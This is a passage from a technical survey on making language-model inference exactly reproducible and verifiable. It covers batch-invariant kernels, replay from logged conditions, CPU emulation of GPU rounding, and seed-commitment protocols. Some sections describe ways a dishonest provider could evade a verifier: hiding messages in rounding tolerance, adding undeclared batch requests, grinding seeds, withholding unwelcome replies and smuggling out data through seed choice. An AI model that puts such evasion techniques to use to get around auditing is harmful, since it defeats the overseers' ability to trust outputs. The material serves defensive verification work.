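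The three models produced exactly the same tokens and log probabilities when 32 prompts ran alone and then together, although each reply had at most eight tokens. CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With a single active request, however, padding made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded batch exceeded 64 entries. CoRun therefore suits bulk jobs better than a chat service with changing demand.

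CoRun gives identical results on repeated runs, regardless of the number of real requests. Its kernels are still not batch-invariant, so changing the maximum batch size from 256 to 128 could change the text, and a verifier would need to know that setting. CoRun's guarantee also does not cover other chips or a different division of the model among GPUs.

LLM-42, the system by Gond and colleagues, lets batches vary and corrects the text afterwards:

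1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, which gives a reproducible first token.
2. It writes a run of further tokens with its ordinary kernels and batches, but holds them back from the user.
3. It feeds these tokens through the model again in one parallel pass of fixed size. This internal check is part of generation and involves no outside verifier.
4. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, followed by the check's own next token, and discards the rest.
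5. It replaces the stored keys and values with those from the check, then continues from there.

Step 5 is necessary because the ordinary pass may have stored slightly different numbers even where the tokens agree. Each check releases at least one token, so generation can't get stuck.

Longer runs make each check more efficient, but a disagreement wastes more tokens. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of its output with runs of 32 tokens and 46.4% with runs of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short runs from several requests together. Only requests that require reproducibility need checks. When one request in 11 required it, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 it produced in normal mode.

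When every request needed a reproducible answer, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the eighth, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues' server handled up to 256 requests at once, so it had to run checks at almost every step. They also tested models whose tokens fail the checks more often, with 18% rejected for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. LLM-42 thus works best when few requests need reproducible answers and the model is dense.

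LLM-42 releases the same text on repeated runs and at any batch size, but only on one type of GPU. An outside verifier with that type of GPU and the same software should be able to replay the text with the checking pass alone, because that pass determines every token after the first.

MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues designed for greedy decoding, skips most of the checks. The server runs a deterministic check only when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. If the check gives a different token, the server uses that token and replaces the keys and values stored for the current position.

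On an A6000 GPU with batches of eight, this method made Llama-3.1-8B fully reproducible while checking 18.6% of steps. It took 29% longer than ordinary decoding, compared with 65% for LLM-42. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had many more near-ties between candidate tokens, so it needed checks at half of all steps and took 85% longer, more than LLM-42's 72%.

The threshold is based on experiments and does not guarantee identical text. If rounding shifts each logit by at most ε, two tokens can swap rank only when their logits differ by less than 2ε. The largest shift that Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. Yet a threshold of 2 still left 1.7% of texts different from the reference, and only a threshold of 4 removed all the differences. MarginGate therefore produced the same text at the batch sizes tested but did not make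 the underlying numbers batch-invariant, so a verifier who compared logits would still find rounding differences at the unchecked steps. To use the method with a seed, a provider would have to apply the threshold to the sums of logit and noise, because those sums determine the token.

### More GPUs and other chips

None of these methods lets a provider change the number of GPUs that share a matrix multiplication, an arrangement known as tensor parallelism. A different number of GPUs groups the partial sums differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this with a fixed binary tree. For eight partial results, the order is always

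((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

One GPU can do all of this. Two GPUs can each compute one of the outer brackets, and four can each compute one of the inner pairs. The brackets stay where they are, so the rounding is the same in all three cases.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave 12 different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, close to the expected eight. One GPU and two GPUs each give a single output across all batch sizes, because two numbers have the same sum in either order. With four or eight GPUs, the standard method of combining results still varies with the batch, so each number of GPUs can give three outputs. Adding the tree reduced the number of outputs per problem to one.

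On four H20 GPUs, inference with both the batch-invariant kernels and the tree took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference. The kernels accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of the increase and the tree for 5 to 30. The method gives identical results across repeated runs and batch sizes, and also across different numbers of GPUs, but it does not guarantee them across different types of GPU.

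Some providers may want to use these kernels anyway for their own purposes, such as reinforcement learning. There, an inference engine generates samples and a separate program uses them to train the model. If the two programs round differently, the training program works with slightly wrong probabilities. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with both programs matched bit for bit. The model reached 73% accuracy, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones.

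Getting the same result across GPU generations requires giving up more, because tensor cores add numbers differently from one generation to the next. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, avoids tensor cores. It converts the 16-bit weights to 32 bits inside the chip and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose rounding an international standard specifies. It also does not use autotuning, in which software times several configurations and keeps the fastest. When the team ran the same autotuning search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, it selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. ReproFuse selects the configuration from the matrix shape alone. For small batches it still splits long sums among cores, but it adds the parts in a fixed order.

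The seven matrix multiplications that had differed between these chips with NVIDIA's library now gave identical bits on all three. Results were also the same at every batch size tested up to 64. Cooper and colleagues then compared the whole texts that three models generated with greedy decoding on four benchmarks. With ordinary kernels, between 31% and 100% of problems had a different text on at least one chip. With ReproFuse, none did in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the twelfth had one changed token, which the team traced to the attention kernel on the H100.

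That kernel is the method's main weakness, because ReproFuse makes results independent of batch size and hardware only in the layers that multiply by the model's weights, which account for most of the arithmetic. The difference between the two highest logits was identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but at only 9.6% when one of the chips was an H100.

ReproFuse is probably much slower than ordinary 16-bit inference. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that also calculates in 32 bits, but Chu and colleagues found that LayerCast took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as 16-bit inference on their A6000 GPU.

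Greater precision can't replace a fixed order of operations, because it makes changed tokens rarer without eliminating them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions with a gap below a small threshold is roughly proportional to that threshold, so rounding errors a tenth as large change about a tenth as many tokens.

Different kinds of chips can be made to agree exactly with little slowdown when one of them would otherwise be idle part of the time. IsoMoE, by Gu and colleagues, runs mixture-of-experts models that are too large for one GPU by leaving some experts on the CPU. Moving an expert between the CPU and GPU normally changes the text, so IsoMoE makes the GPU copy the CPU's arithmetic step by step. One CPU instruction has no GPU equivalent, so the GPU looks up its result in a table covering all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. In a test on 160 mathematics problems, moving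 experts changed at least 159 outputs without this copying and none with it. The copying caused no measurable loss of speed because the CPU was the bottleneck. IsoMoE makes this CPU and GPU agree for a given batch, but it doesn't guarantee the same result at different batch sizes.

### Does determinism suppress variety?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference suppresses useful variety in a model's outputs. Gond and colleagues cite it to support making only some requests deterministic, such as audits and regression tests, and leaving randomness in creative tasks.

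Batch-invariant kernels keep the arithmetic the same at any batch size, but the seed can still vary. A new seed gives new noise and usually a different text, and over many seeds the texts follow the base distribution as before. A provider can draw a fresh seed for every request and record it so that the output can be replayed exactly. The kernels remove the variation that comes from rounding, which was never a good source of variety because it depends on server load.

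The objection does hold for greedy decoding, which uses no seed. Fixed kernels then limit it to exactly one text per prompt, even if the model could give other good answers. They can also make a measurement look more reliable than it is. Yuan and colleagues recorded widely varying accuracy scores. With fixed kernels, an evaluator would get the same score every time and would no longer see the variation that gave reason to distrust any single score.

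The same applies to an evaluation that runs each prompt once with a fixed seed. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt 10% of the time, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and if it does, repeating the run with the same seed will miss it again. A hundred runs with different seeds can each be just as reproducible, and they would almost certainly find the dangerous answer, since the chance that they all miss it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

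## Replaying the rounding exactly from recorded conditions

A provider can keep its fast kernels and still make its outputs exactly repeatable if it records the conditions that determined the order of addition. A verifier who recreates those conditions should get the same rounding errors, and so the same logits down to the last bit. Cankaya proposes this approach, which needs no change to the inference engine but works only if the record includes everything that affects the rounding.

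### What the provider records

The table lists the conditions and what happened when Cankaya changed them. The attention backend is the library that runs attention, and the quantisation kernel is the program that expands compressed weights.

| Condition | What it affects | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Addition inside tensor cores, approximation of functions such as exponentials | Different results, except between close relatives such as the H100 and H200 |
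| Model weights, in the number format used | Every product and sum | Largest differences of all |
| Software versions | Which kernels run | Internal values 1–5% apart between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, identical between 12.8 and 12.9 |
| Attention backend | Order of addition in attention | Second-largest differences |
| Quantisation kernel | Order of addition, use of atomic additions | Repeated runs matched with Marlin but not with exllama |
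| Division of the model among GPUs | Which partial sums each GPU holds | None when each GPU held whole layers |
| Batch size at each forward pass | Matrix shapes, and so the choice of kernel | Usually different results |

The provider settles the first six conditions when it starts a server, so it can record them once. Only the batch size changes during service, as requests arrive and finish. In the simplest case, recording it adds one integer per forward pass to the log. A 600-token reply takes about 600 passes, and requests in the same batch share these integers. The verifier also needs the prompt, the seed and the sampling settings, but these don't affect how the chip rounds.

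### Tests on unmodified engines

Cankaya ran vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without modifying them or turning on their determinism settings. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in formats from bf16 down to 4-bit integers, and most prompts had about 10,000 tokens. To compare decoding under different conditions, Cankaya fed both runs the same tokens so that an early difference could not change later inputs.

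The repeated runs described earlier had exactly matching internal values in the Transformers library, but in vLLM only the log probabilities of tokens could be compared, because its public interface exposes nothing else. Three mixture-of-experts models also gave identical results across runs on texts of about 120,000 tokens. A fourth, Kimi-K2-Thinking, did not, and Cankaya traced the variation to the kernel that expands its 4-bit weights.

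In another test, seven GPU products each processed the same prompt ten times. Every product repeated its own results exactly. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. The paper attributes the remaining differences to boundaries between chip architectures, but the A40 and A100 gave different results even though both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. A record should therefore name the product, not just its generation.

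In decode, groups of batch sizes that gave the same result, such as four and five, became rarer as the text grew longer. In prefill, matches became more common with length, and above about 4,000 tokens every batch size tested gave the same result, probably because the library used one kernel for all matrices that large.

### When one integer is not enough

Many servers combine prefill for new requests with decode for others in a single forward pass. Batch size alone doesn't fully describe such a pass. Cankaya notes that the record must also include each request's phase and length.

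Padding can also affect the output, because software that pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest one changes the shape of the calculation when a neighbour's length changes. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran prompts repeatedly at fixed batch sizes of up to 16, with different neighbours each time. With ordinary padding, two runs of the same prompt produced the same text only 53% of the time. Padding every row to a fixed width raised this to 100%. In vLLM, fixed-width padding took 5% to 7% longer than ordinary inference and less than half as long as the batch-invariant mode.

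A third complication is prefix caching, where the server reuses stored values for an opening it has already processed, such as a shared system prompt. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that turning on prefix caching changed between 30% and 52% of texts, depending on the model. An exact replay therefore needs to know which part of each prompt was already in the cache, which changes during service, as the batch size does.

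These complications all concern the shape of the calculation, so the verifier still doesn't need to see other customers' texts. A fuller record would give the number of new and stored tokens for each request in each pass, and any padding. Because a request's stored text grows by one token per decode step, the server could keep this record compact by logging only when requests join or leave, how it divides their prompts into passes, and what it takes from the cache.

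The greater burden falls on the verifier. Checking a finished text in one parallel pass changes the matrix shapes. When Cankaya checked decode this way on the same type of GPU, the resulting deviation hid the effect of a wrong batch size. With ordinary kernels, an exact replay must repeat the decode steps one by one at the original batch size, even if the verifier checks only one request and fills the other places in the batch with dummy text. The verifier then loses most of the speed advantage of already having the output.

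### Reproducing a GPU's rounding on a CPU

A verifier who doesn't have the provider's type of GPU can imitate its rounding in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator for this that runs entirely on a CPU. Its central part imitates the tensor core, which adds a group of products to a running total as follows:

1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the running total.
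3. Line up all the terms with that exponent in a window of fixed width, and cut off any bits that fall below the window. On the A100 the window has 26 bits, 24 of them after the binary point.
4. Add the terms as integers, which is exact.
5. Truncate the sum to fp32 and keep it as the new running total.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out such rules by feeding tensor cores carefully chosen numbers. For example, they made two of the products 1 and −1, so that the correct sum equaled the third product. On an Ampere chip, a third product of 2⁻²⁴ survived, but 2⁻²⁵ fell below the window and the result was zero. A third product of 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ came out as 2⁻²⁴, whereas standard rounding would have given 2⁻²³, which shows that the chip truncates.

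Hopper chips such as the H100 keep one more bit and add all 16 products at once, while the A100 adds eight and then the other eight. Suppose the first eight products include 1 and −1, the second eight include 2⁻³⁰, and the rest are zero. By these rules, the A100 cancels the 1 and −1 first and returns 2⁻³⁰. The H100 aligns all the products with 1, loses the 2⁻³⁰ and returns zero.

The emulator also needs the GPU's values for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots. The GPU approximates these with built-in tables, and its results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two steps in the last binary digit. Cankaya ran the instructions for these functions on real GPUs and stored the results in tables, so the verifier no longer needs the GPU. The table for exponentials covers every possible 32-bit input and takes up 4 gigabytes.

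Finally, the emulator must add groups of products in the same order as the kernel. The order matters because the running total can have the largest exponent in step 2, and the largest exponent determines how many bits of the next products survive. The emulator also rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU writes a bf16 result to memory. Attention takes more work to emulate because FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, processes the text in blocks and rescales its running totals between blocks. Cankaya had to reproduce this rescaling, including a place where the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition so that the chip rounds once instead of twice.

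Cankaya first matched the emulator to CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source, but an NVIDIA programming interface reports which kernel cuBLAS will use for a given matrix shape. Cankaya recorded this for each GPU model and sorted the kernels into four patterns of addition.

### What the emulator has reproduced, and how slowly

All the validation used Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

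| Part | GPU | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | A100, L40S | 100 to 4,000 | Exact match with CUTLASS and cuBLAS |
| Feed-forward block | L40 | 256 and 8,000 | Exact match with CUTLASS |
| Feed-forward block | H100 | 100 to 4,000 | Exact match, except for one cuBLAS multiplication at 100 tokens |
| Attention block | A100 | 4,000 | Exact match for all 71 million values |
| Full forward pass | A100 | 32 and 250 | Exact match |

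In the H100 exception, 37.9% of the values differed. cuBLAS had chosen a kernel from the nvjet family, whose order of addition NVIDIA does not publish. The tests processed whole texts in one pass, as prefill does, so they don't show whether the emulator can reproduce token-by-token decode. They also didn't include mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya inspected Qwen's router code and found only operations the emulator already handles.

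Cankaya estimates that imitating the order of addition makes the emulator at least ten times slower than ordinary CPU arithmetic, but gives no running time. Badash and colleagues timed their own simulator, which covers only matrix multiplication. On an Apple M4 Pro, it took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, depending on the number format and the chip it imitated. At the peak speed that Gond and colleagues measured for cuBLAS on an H100, the same multiplication takes about a quarter of a millisecond. At the simulator's speed, the matrix multiplications for a text of 6,000 tokens would take about five hours for a model with 4 billion parameters and about five days for one that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

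That code is an unoptimised baseline, and Cankaya expects much better performance from server processors. The paper estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each day, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take three CPUs, or 30 with the tenfold slowdown. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, it estimates 275 CPUs before the slowdown. That figure assumes processors running at their theoretical peak, while the smaller estimate assumes 60% of that peak. At 60%, the larger job would need about 460 CPUs, or 4,600 with the slowdown, which is far more than the "tens to hundreds" given in the paper's main text.

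### Should every bit have to match?

Cankaya wants to deter providers who cheat only where they expect not to be caught. If the verifier accepts small deviations, such a provider can hide a message or a software change in them and blame any mismatch on rounding. Scores that tolerate mismatches can limit how much a provider hides but not eliminate it. With complete records and exact replay, the provider can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, so any mismatch fails the check.

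The best evidence for this position comes from replays on different hardware. Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100 with some conditions deliberately misreported, and compared the resulting deviation with the deviation caused by the GPU change alone. In prefill, misreporting which of two 4-bit weight formats was used made the deviation 26.7 times as large. A wrong attention backend, tested in both directions between the two GPUs, made it 10.5 times as large. But a wrong batch size made it only 1.08 times as large, which is indistinguishable from the hardware difference. A verifier whose tolerance is wide enough to allow for a different GPU would therefore miss a provider adding undeclared requests to its batches.

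Exact replay can catch extra requests in a batch, but not always. The rounding might not change when a fifth request is added to a batch of four, or when extra requests run during the prefill of long prompts. Batch-invariant kernels would hide the batch size completely, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require providers to use kernels whose rounding depends on it.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) also requires bit-exact recomputation, but for fine-tuning, because a provider could otherwise stay within the tolerance at every check while gradually shifting the model. This argument is weaker for inference because the weights don't change between requests, so a deviation can carry over only through the tokens and stored values of the same text.

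Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, object that deterministic replay gives up mature vendor libraries and depends on brittle constraints. The first objection applies to methods that replace the vendor's kernels, but Cankaya's method keeps them. The second is more serious because a software update can invalidate a replay setup, as the change between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 shows. Even a driver update can do so, according to Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, because the driver sometimes compiles a program's GPU code when the program starts.

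A recorded setup may also produce different outputs from run to run. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with one prompt, greedy decoding and no other requests, and got two different texts in four runs. The variation disappeared when they turned off the default attention backend, which came from NVIDIA's closed-source cuDNN library. They did not identify the cause inside the library. Atomic additions could explain it, but a verifier can't inspect the closed code to check. Qi and colleagues therefore require every deployment to be tested before anyone relies on it.

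Yang and colleagues have largely answered the objection about closed libraries for matrix multiplication. They put a large number, its negative and a tiny number into a sum that otherwise contained only zeros. If the tiny number is added to the large one before the negative is, rounding erases the tiny number. By moving the numbers around, they could see where cuBLAS divides a sum. In one sum of 576 terms, they kept the tiny number in first place and moved the large number and its negative further along. The tiny number vanished until the pair reached the 193rd place, so the first part has 192 terms.

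Yang and colleagues used this method to rebuild cuBLAS's arithmetic for three types of GPU, including the H100. On the newest, the GB300, their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 matrix shapes in fp16. In those 60, cuBLAS was wrong because it left out the last few terms of the sum. For example, it returned 8,640 for a sum of 8,648 ones. The affected shapes depend on the library version, so an exact replay would have to reproduce the mistakes of the version originally used. PyTorch's standard multiplication function does not trigger this particular bug. Each combination of GPU and library generation also needs its own table. For attention, the researchers offer only a theoretical description.

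Yao and colleagues avoid this work by accepting small deviations in each operation. They measured normal deviations across four GPU models and used them to set the limits. In their tests, these limits rejected no honest results and stopped every attack. But the tests used fp32, where rounding errors are much smaller than in bf16, so the limits could be tighter than most language model services could use.

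Exact replay is a reasonable demand on a single provider that can log every update and keep old software available, as an arms-control agreement might require. It is much less suited to a marketplace where many owners run different GPUs. Even under an agreement, a mismatch shows only that the output doesn't fit the record. The provider can no longer attribute the mismatch to rounding, but it can still attribute it to poor record-keeping, because an unlogged driver update can cause the same failure as deliberate tampering.

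## Who chooses the seed, and when

A replay can match to the last bit even if the provider picked the seed because it liked the resulting text. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant which phone to buy, and one phone maker pays the provider for recommendations. In honest samples, the model recommends that maker's phone 1% of the time. The provider runs the prompt with 1,000 seeds, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, of getting at least one reply that recommends the phone. It sends one of those replies and logs its seed. The verifier reruns the prompt with that seed, gets the same text and accepts the reply.

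Recording the seed doesn't prevent an operator from trying several seeds and declaring the one it prefers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose operator records a declared seed in a receipt. In the paper's tests, two H100 machines gave identical logits and tokens in all 10,000 runs. A user can therefore confirm that the declared seed yields the text, but can't tell whether the operator tried others first. Karvonen and colleagues treat the seed as part of the specification both parties have agreed on, so their test also relies on someone having chosen it fairly.

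### What a thousand tries can achieve

Trying n seeds makes no text more than n times as likely. To see why, let p be the text's probability under the base distribution. The provider can send this text only if at least one of the n seeds yields it. Each seed does so with probability p, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

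P(provider sends the text) ≤ p + p + … + p = np

The same argument holds for any set of texts and any rule for choosing among them. With 1,000 seeds, a one-in-a-million reply goes out at most once in a thousand requests. For the phone recommendation, np is 10, and because this is more than 1, it sets no limit.

The KL divergence measures the average effect on the texts that the provider sends. If q(y) is the probability that the provider sends text y, and p(y) is its base probability, then

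KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the limit is 5.91 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits.

The formula comes from ranking all texts by how much the provider likes them. Let u be the share of honest samples that rank below a given text. For one honest sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a text at rank u by that factor. The average of ln u over the chosen texts is −1/n, so the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

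This calculation assumes that no two seeds yield the same text. Repeats leave the provider with less to choose from. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which earlier papers had given as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, where a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds one bit, however many samples the provider draws. But if no text has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for most long replies.

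Their theorem covers a provider who ranks texts by a fixed score. It extends to any other rule because a set of texts with base probability t has at most a 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ chance of selection under any rule, and a fixed ranking already gives its top texts that chance.

| Seeds tried | Largest factor for any text | Limit on KL divergence | Chance of finding a reply that makes up 1% of honest samples |
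|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 bits | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 bits | 9.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 bits | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 99.996% |

A provider looking for a seed that produces the reply it wants may not need to generate 1,000 full replies to every request, which would take a lot of compute. The logits for the first token don't depend on the seed. If that token determines the answer, as with "Yes" or "No", the provider can compute the logits once and then generate only new random noise for each seed. Forcing a whole text is much harder, since a text with probability p takes about 1/p tries on average. An intruder who smuggles out data through the choice of seed also needs many tries. Making a hash of the reply begin with ten chosen bits takes about 1,000, and every further bit doubles the number.

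### Fixing the seed before anyone sees the output

The simplest remedy is a hash commitment. A hash function turns data into a short digest, and if the function is good, nobody can find two inputs with the same digest. The provider picks a seed, attaches a long random string so that nobody can guess the input, and publishes the digest of the combined data before the prompt arrives. It later reveals the seed and the string, and the verifier recomputes the digest to check that it matches. The provider can't switch seeds after publishing the digest, provided that a trustworthy log shows when it was published.

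The provider still picks the seed, however, and may know the prompt in advance, for example if it is a benchmark question. It can even favour a token without knowing the prompt. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, give a formula for the exponential form of Gumbel-max sampling. If a token has probability p and its noise at some position is x, it wins with probability

e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all values of x, this probability equals p, as it should. But a provider who searches 1,000 seeds can expect to find one that gives "Yes" a noise value of about 0.001 at the first position. With that seed, the sampler picks "Yes" about 98% of the time on prompts where the model gives it a probability of 5%.

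To prevent this, the seed should also depend on a random number that the provider learns only after committing itself:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a random secret s.
2. The client sends the prompt. The provider returns a signed receipt that contains a request number, the settings and the full prompt, including any text the provider adds.
3. The client sends a fresh random number r.
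4. The provider hashes s, r and the receipt to get the seed, then generates the reply.
5. The provider opens the commitment to the verifier, who recomputes the seed and replays the reply.

If either the client or the provider is honest, the other can't steer the seed, because it has to fix its own number without knowing the honest party's. This only works if the client fixes r and the provider fixes s before either sees the other's number. With the public seed in *VeriLLM*, for example, a party that can see all the other commitments before posting its own could try variants until it gets a hash it wants. A provider and client who work together can produce any seed they like, so an outside inspector can't rely on this protocol when the provider may control the client.

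Two recent systems that produce cryptographic proofs of inference each leave out part of this protocol. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) computes the seed by hashing the client's random number, a commitment to the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. The provider contributes no secret, so a client who has the weights can compute the outputs for many random numbers and send the one that makes the model look worst. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) derives the noise from a committed secret key, the client's random number and a second number that the server draws for each attempt. The server's number stops clients from reusing the same noise to probe the model's logits. But the server draws it after receiving the client's number, so a dishonest provider can try 1,000 values before choosing one. Song explicitly excludes this attack from the threat model.

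A verifiable random function replaces the one-time secret with a key the provider can reuse. The provider publishes a public key and uses the matching secret key to compute a seed from each request, along with a short proof that anyone can check with the public key. RFC 9381 specifies these functions. Each key allows only one seed per request, so the provider can't choose among seeds once it has published its key and received the request. It can still try many keys before publishing one, and it can compute the seeds for prompts it expects. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem that a client can't tell whether a remote party computed random numbers in advance. Including r in the function's input solves the problem if the client is honest.

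If no client is trustworthy, r can come from a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random value at regular intervals. The provider logs the request, then uses the next value to compute the seed. The beacon's operators must not reveal values early or choose them to suit the provider, and the provider must be able to prove from the log that the request came first. The reply also can't begin until the beacon publishes the next value. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses a beacon to choose what to audit, and its verifier rejects a proof checked against the wrong beacon value.

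### Withheld replies, retries and edited prompts

None of these protocols forces the provider to deliver the reply, which it sees before the client does. If it dislikes the reply, it can falsely report a crash and ask the client to try again with a new random number. If 10% of honest replies would be unwelcome, a single retry reduces that share to 1%. Each retry amounts to trying another seed, so the limits in the table apply too.

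Exchanging more messages can reduce this advantage, but Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't eliminate it this way. If they flip a coin over r rounds, and an honest party must settle on a result even when the other stops early, at least one of them can bias the result by an amount on the order of 1/r.

The practical remedy is to make refusals visible and ensure that the server gains nothing from them. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send their random numbers only after the server has committed to answering, as it does with the signed receipt in the protocol above. If the server really crashes, it should finish the request later with the same seed, so that a crash never gives it another draw.

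Counting refusals also limits the provider's influence. If it withholds a fraction w of replies and clients don't retry, the KL divergence of the delivered replies from the base distribution is at most −log₂(1 − w) bits. Withholding half the replies gives at most one bit, and withholding 1% gives about 0.014 bits. But a provider can hide important information even with a low refusal rate. If 0.5% of the model's replies contain an admission of a dangerous fault, withholding only those replies suppresses the admission completely.

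Repeated requests create another opportunity for selection. If the seed depends only on the prompt, the same question always gets the same answer, and a "regenerate" button does nothing. A request number or a new r allows different answers, but then the provider can pose as a customer, ask a question 1,000 times and publish one answer as typical. A hostile user can do the same to embarrass the provider. Each answer passes an exact replay, so readers also need to know how many times whoever published it asked the question.

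A provider that can add a space or change a date in its hidden instructions can try 1,000 variants and keep the best reply, just as it could by trying new seeds. It must therefore fix its part of the prompt before it learns r. Solberg requires the client to receive the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, while Song's published commitment to the model also covers the hidden prompts. The provider must also fix the sampling settings and the stopping rule in advance. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the proof because a server could otherwise cut off a reply at a convenient point and the shortened text would still match.

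The provider may also be able to influence the output through the batch size, which an exact replay has to match. It could run one seed at many batch sizes and keep the output it prefers, because rounding differences can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. The verifier would recreate that batch size and accept the result. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this. Without them, the verifier needs evidence that the batch size came from real traffic.

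Because most of these tricks require extra runs, providers should number every request and log it before anyone can know its seed. The log should record exactly one outcome for each number, a reply or a refusal, and the seed should depend on the number. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one, the provider can't quietly delete an entry after others have seen a later one. An auditor could then see that a published answer was the best of 1,000. This works only if the log contains every request, including the provider's own. Song avoids a counter that clients can see, because it would reveal how many requests other customers make. A separate counter for each customer would not reveal this.

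### One seed for many requests

When many requests share a seed, their replies are no longer independent of each other. Liu and Han describe how this happens in vLLM 0.10.2. If a user submits a list of prompts with one set of sampling settings that includes a seed, vLLM creates a separate generator for each request but starts them all in the same state, so every request gets the same noise at the same position. Each reply is still a valid sample on its own, so no test of a single reply can detect the problem.

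Liu and Han had small models continue thousands of unrelated Wikipedia passages using a shared seed. At step 14, the token for "in" had very low noise, and StableLM-2-1.6B wrote it there in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about five expected. In five models, 6% to 9% of texts opened with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed.

The effect grew when models were trained on their own output, with the same seed reused in every round. After three rounds, the share of distinct four-word phrases in StableLM-2-1.6B's texts fell from 98% to 15%. The phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions", which appeared in two of the first 800 texts, now appeared in all 800. With a separate seed for each request, the share of distinct phrases stayed above 99%.

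Shared seeds can also mislead an auditor who uses 1,000 replies to estimate how often a model behaves dangerously. The replies contain less information than 1,000 independent ones, so the estimate is less reliable than it seems. Hashing a master secret with each request number gives every request its own seed and keeps all of them replayable.

### What a seed fixes in real software

When vLLM 0.10.2 runs on a GPU, the noise for a seeded request depends only on the seed, the step and the token's ID. The first 32,000 noise values were identical for vocabularies ranging from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

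For unseeded requests, vLLM draws the noise for the whole batch in one call, and Hugging Face's library does the same for all requests. A request's noise can then depend on its place in the batch and on how many draws came before. The method of Rinberg and colleagues avoids this by hashing the seed with the token's position. If a user asks for several replies to one prompt, SGLang's deterministic mode gives them all the same seed, which should make them identical.

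The software version matters too. Liu and Han sent 64 identical prompts to vLLM with one seed and asked for 64 replies to each. Version 0.5.4 produced 64 distinct texts and repeated the same 64 for every prompt. Version 0.10.2 produced 166, because rounding differences made some copies diverge. A replay record should therefore identify the random number generator, the order of draws, the device and the library version. It should also include any penalties for repeated words, which vLLM applies to the logits before sampling.

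Liu and Han also tested whether they could replay vLLM's output in different software. They took 24 texts from each of two models, all of which vLLM had generated with seed 42, and rebuilt the noise from that seed. They then replayed the texts with Hugging Face's library, returning to the original text after each mismatch.

| Tokens that matched | StableLM-2-1.6B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct seed, all tokens | 98.2% | 97.7% |
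| Correct seed, tokens that were not the most probable | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Wrong seed, all tokens | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| Wrong seed, tokens that were not the most probable | 4.4% | 4.2% |

With the wrong seed, at least a fifth of all tokens still matched, mostly where the model gave one option a high probability. The right and wrong seeds are much easier to tell apart on tokens that were not the most probable, because those are usually sampled only with the right noise.

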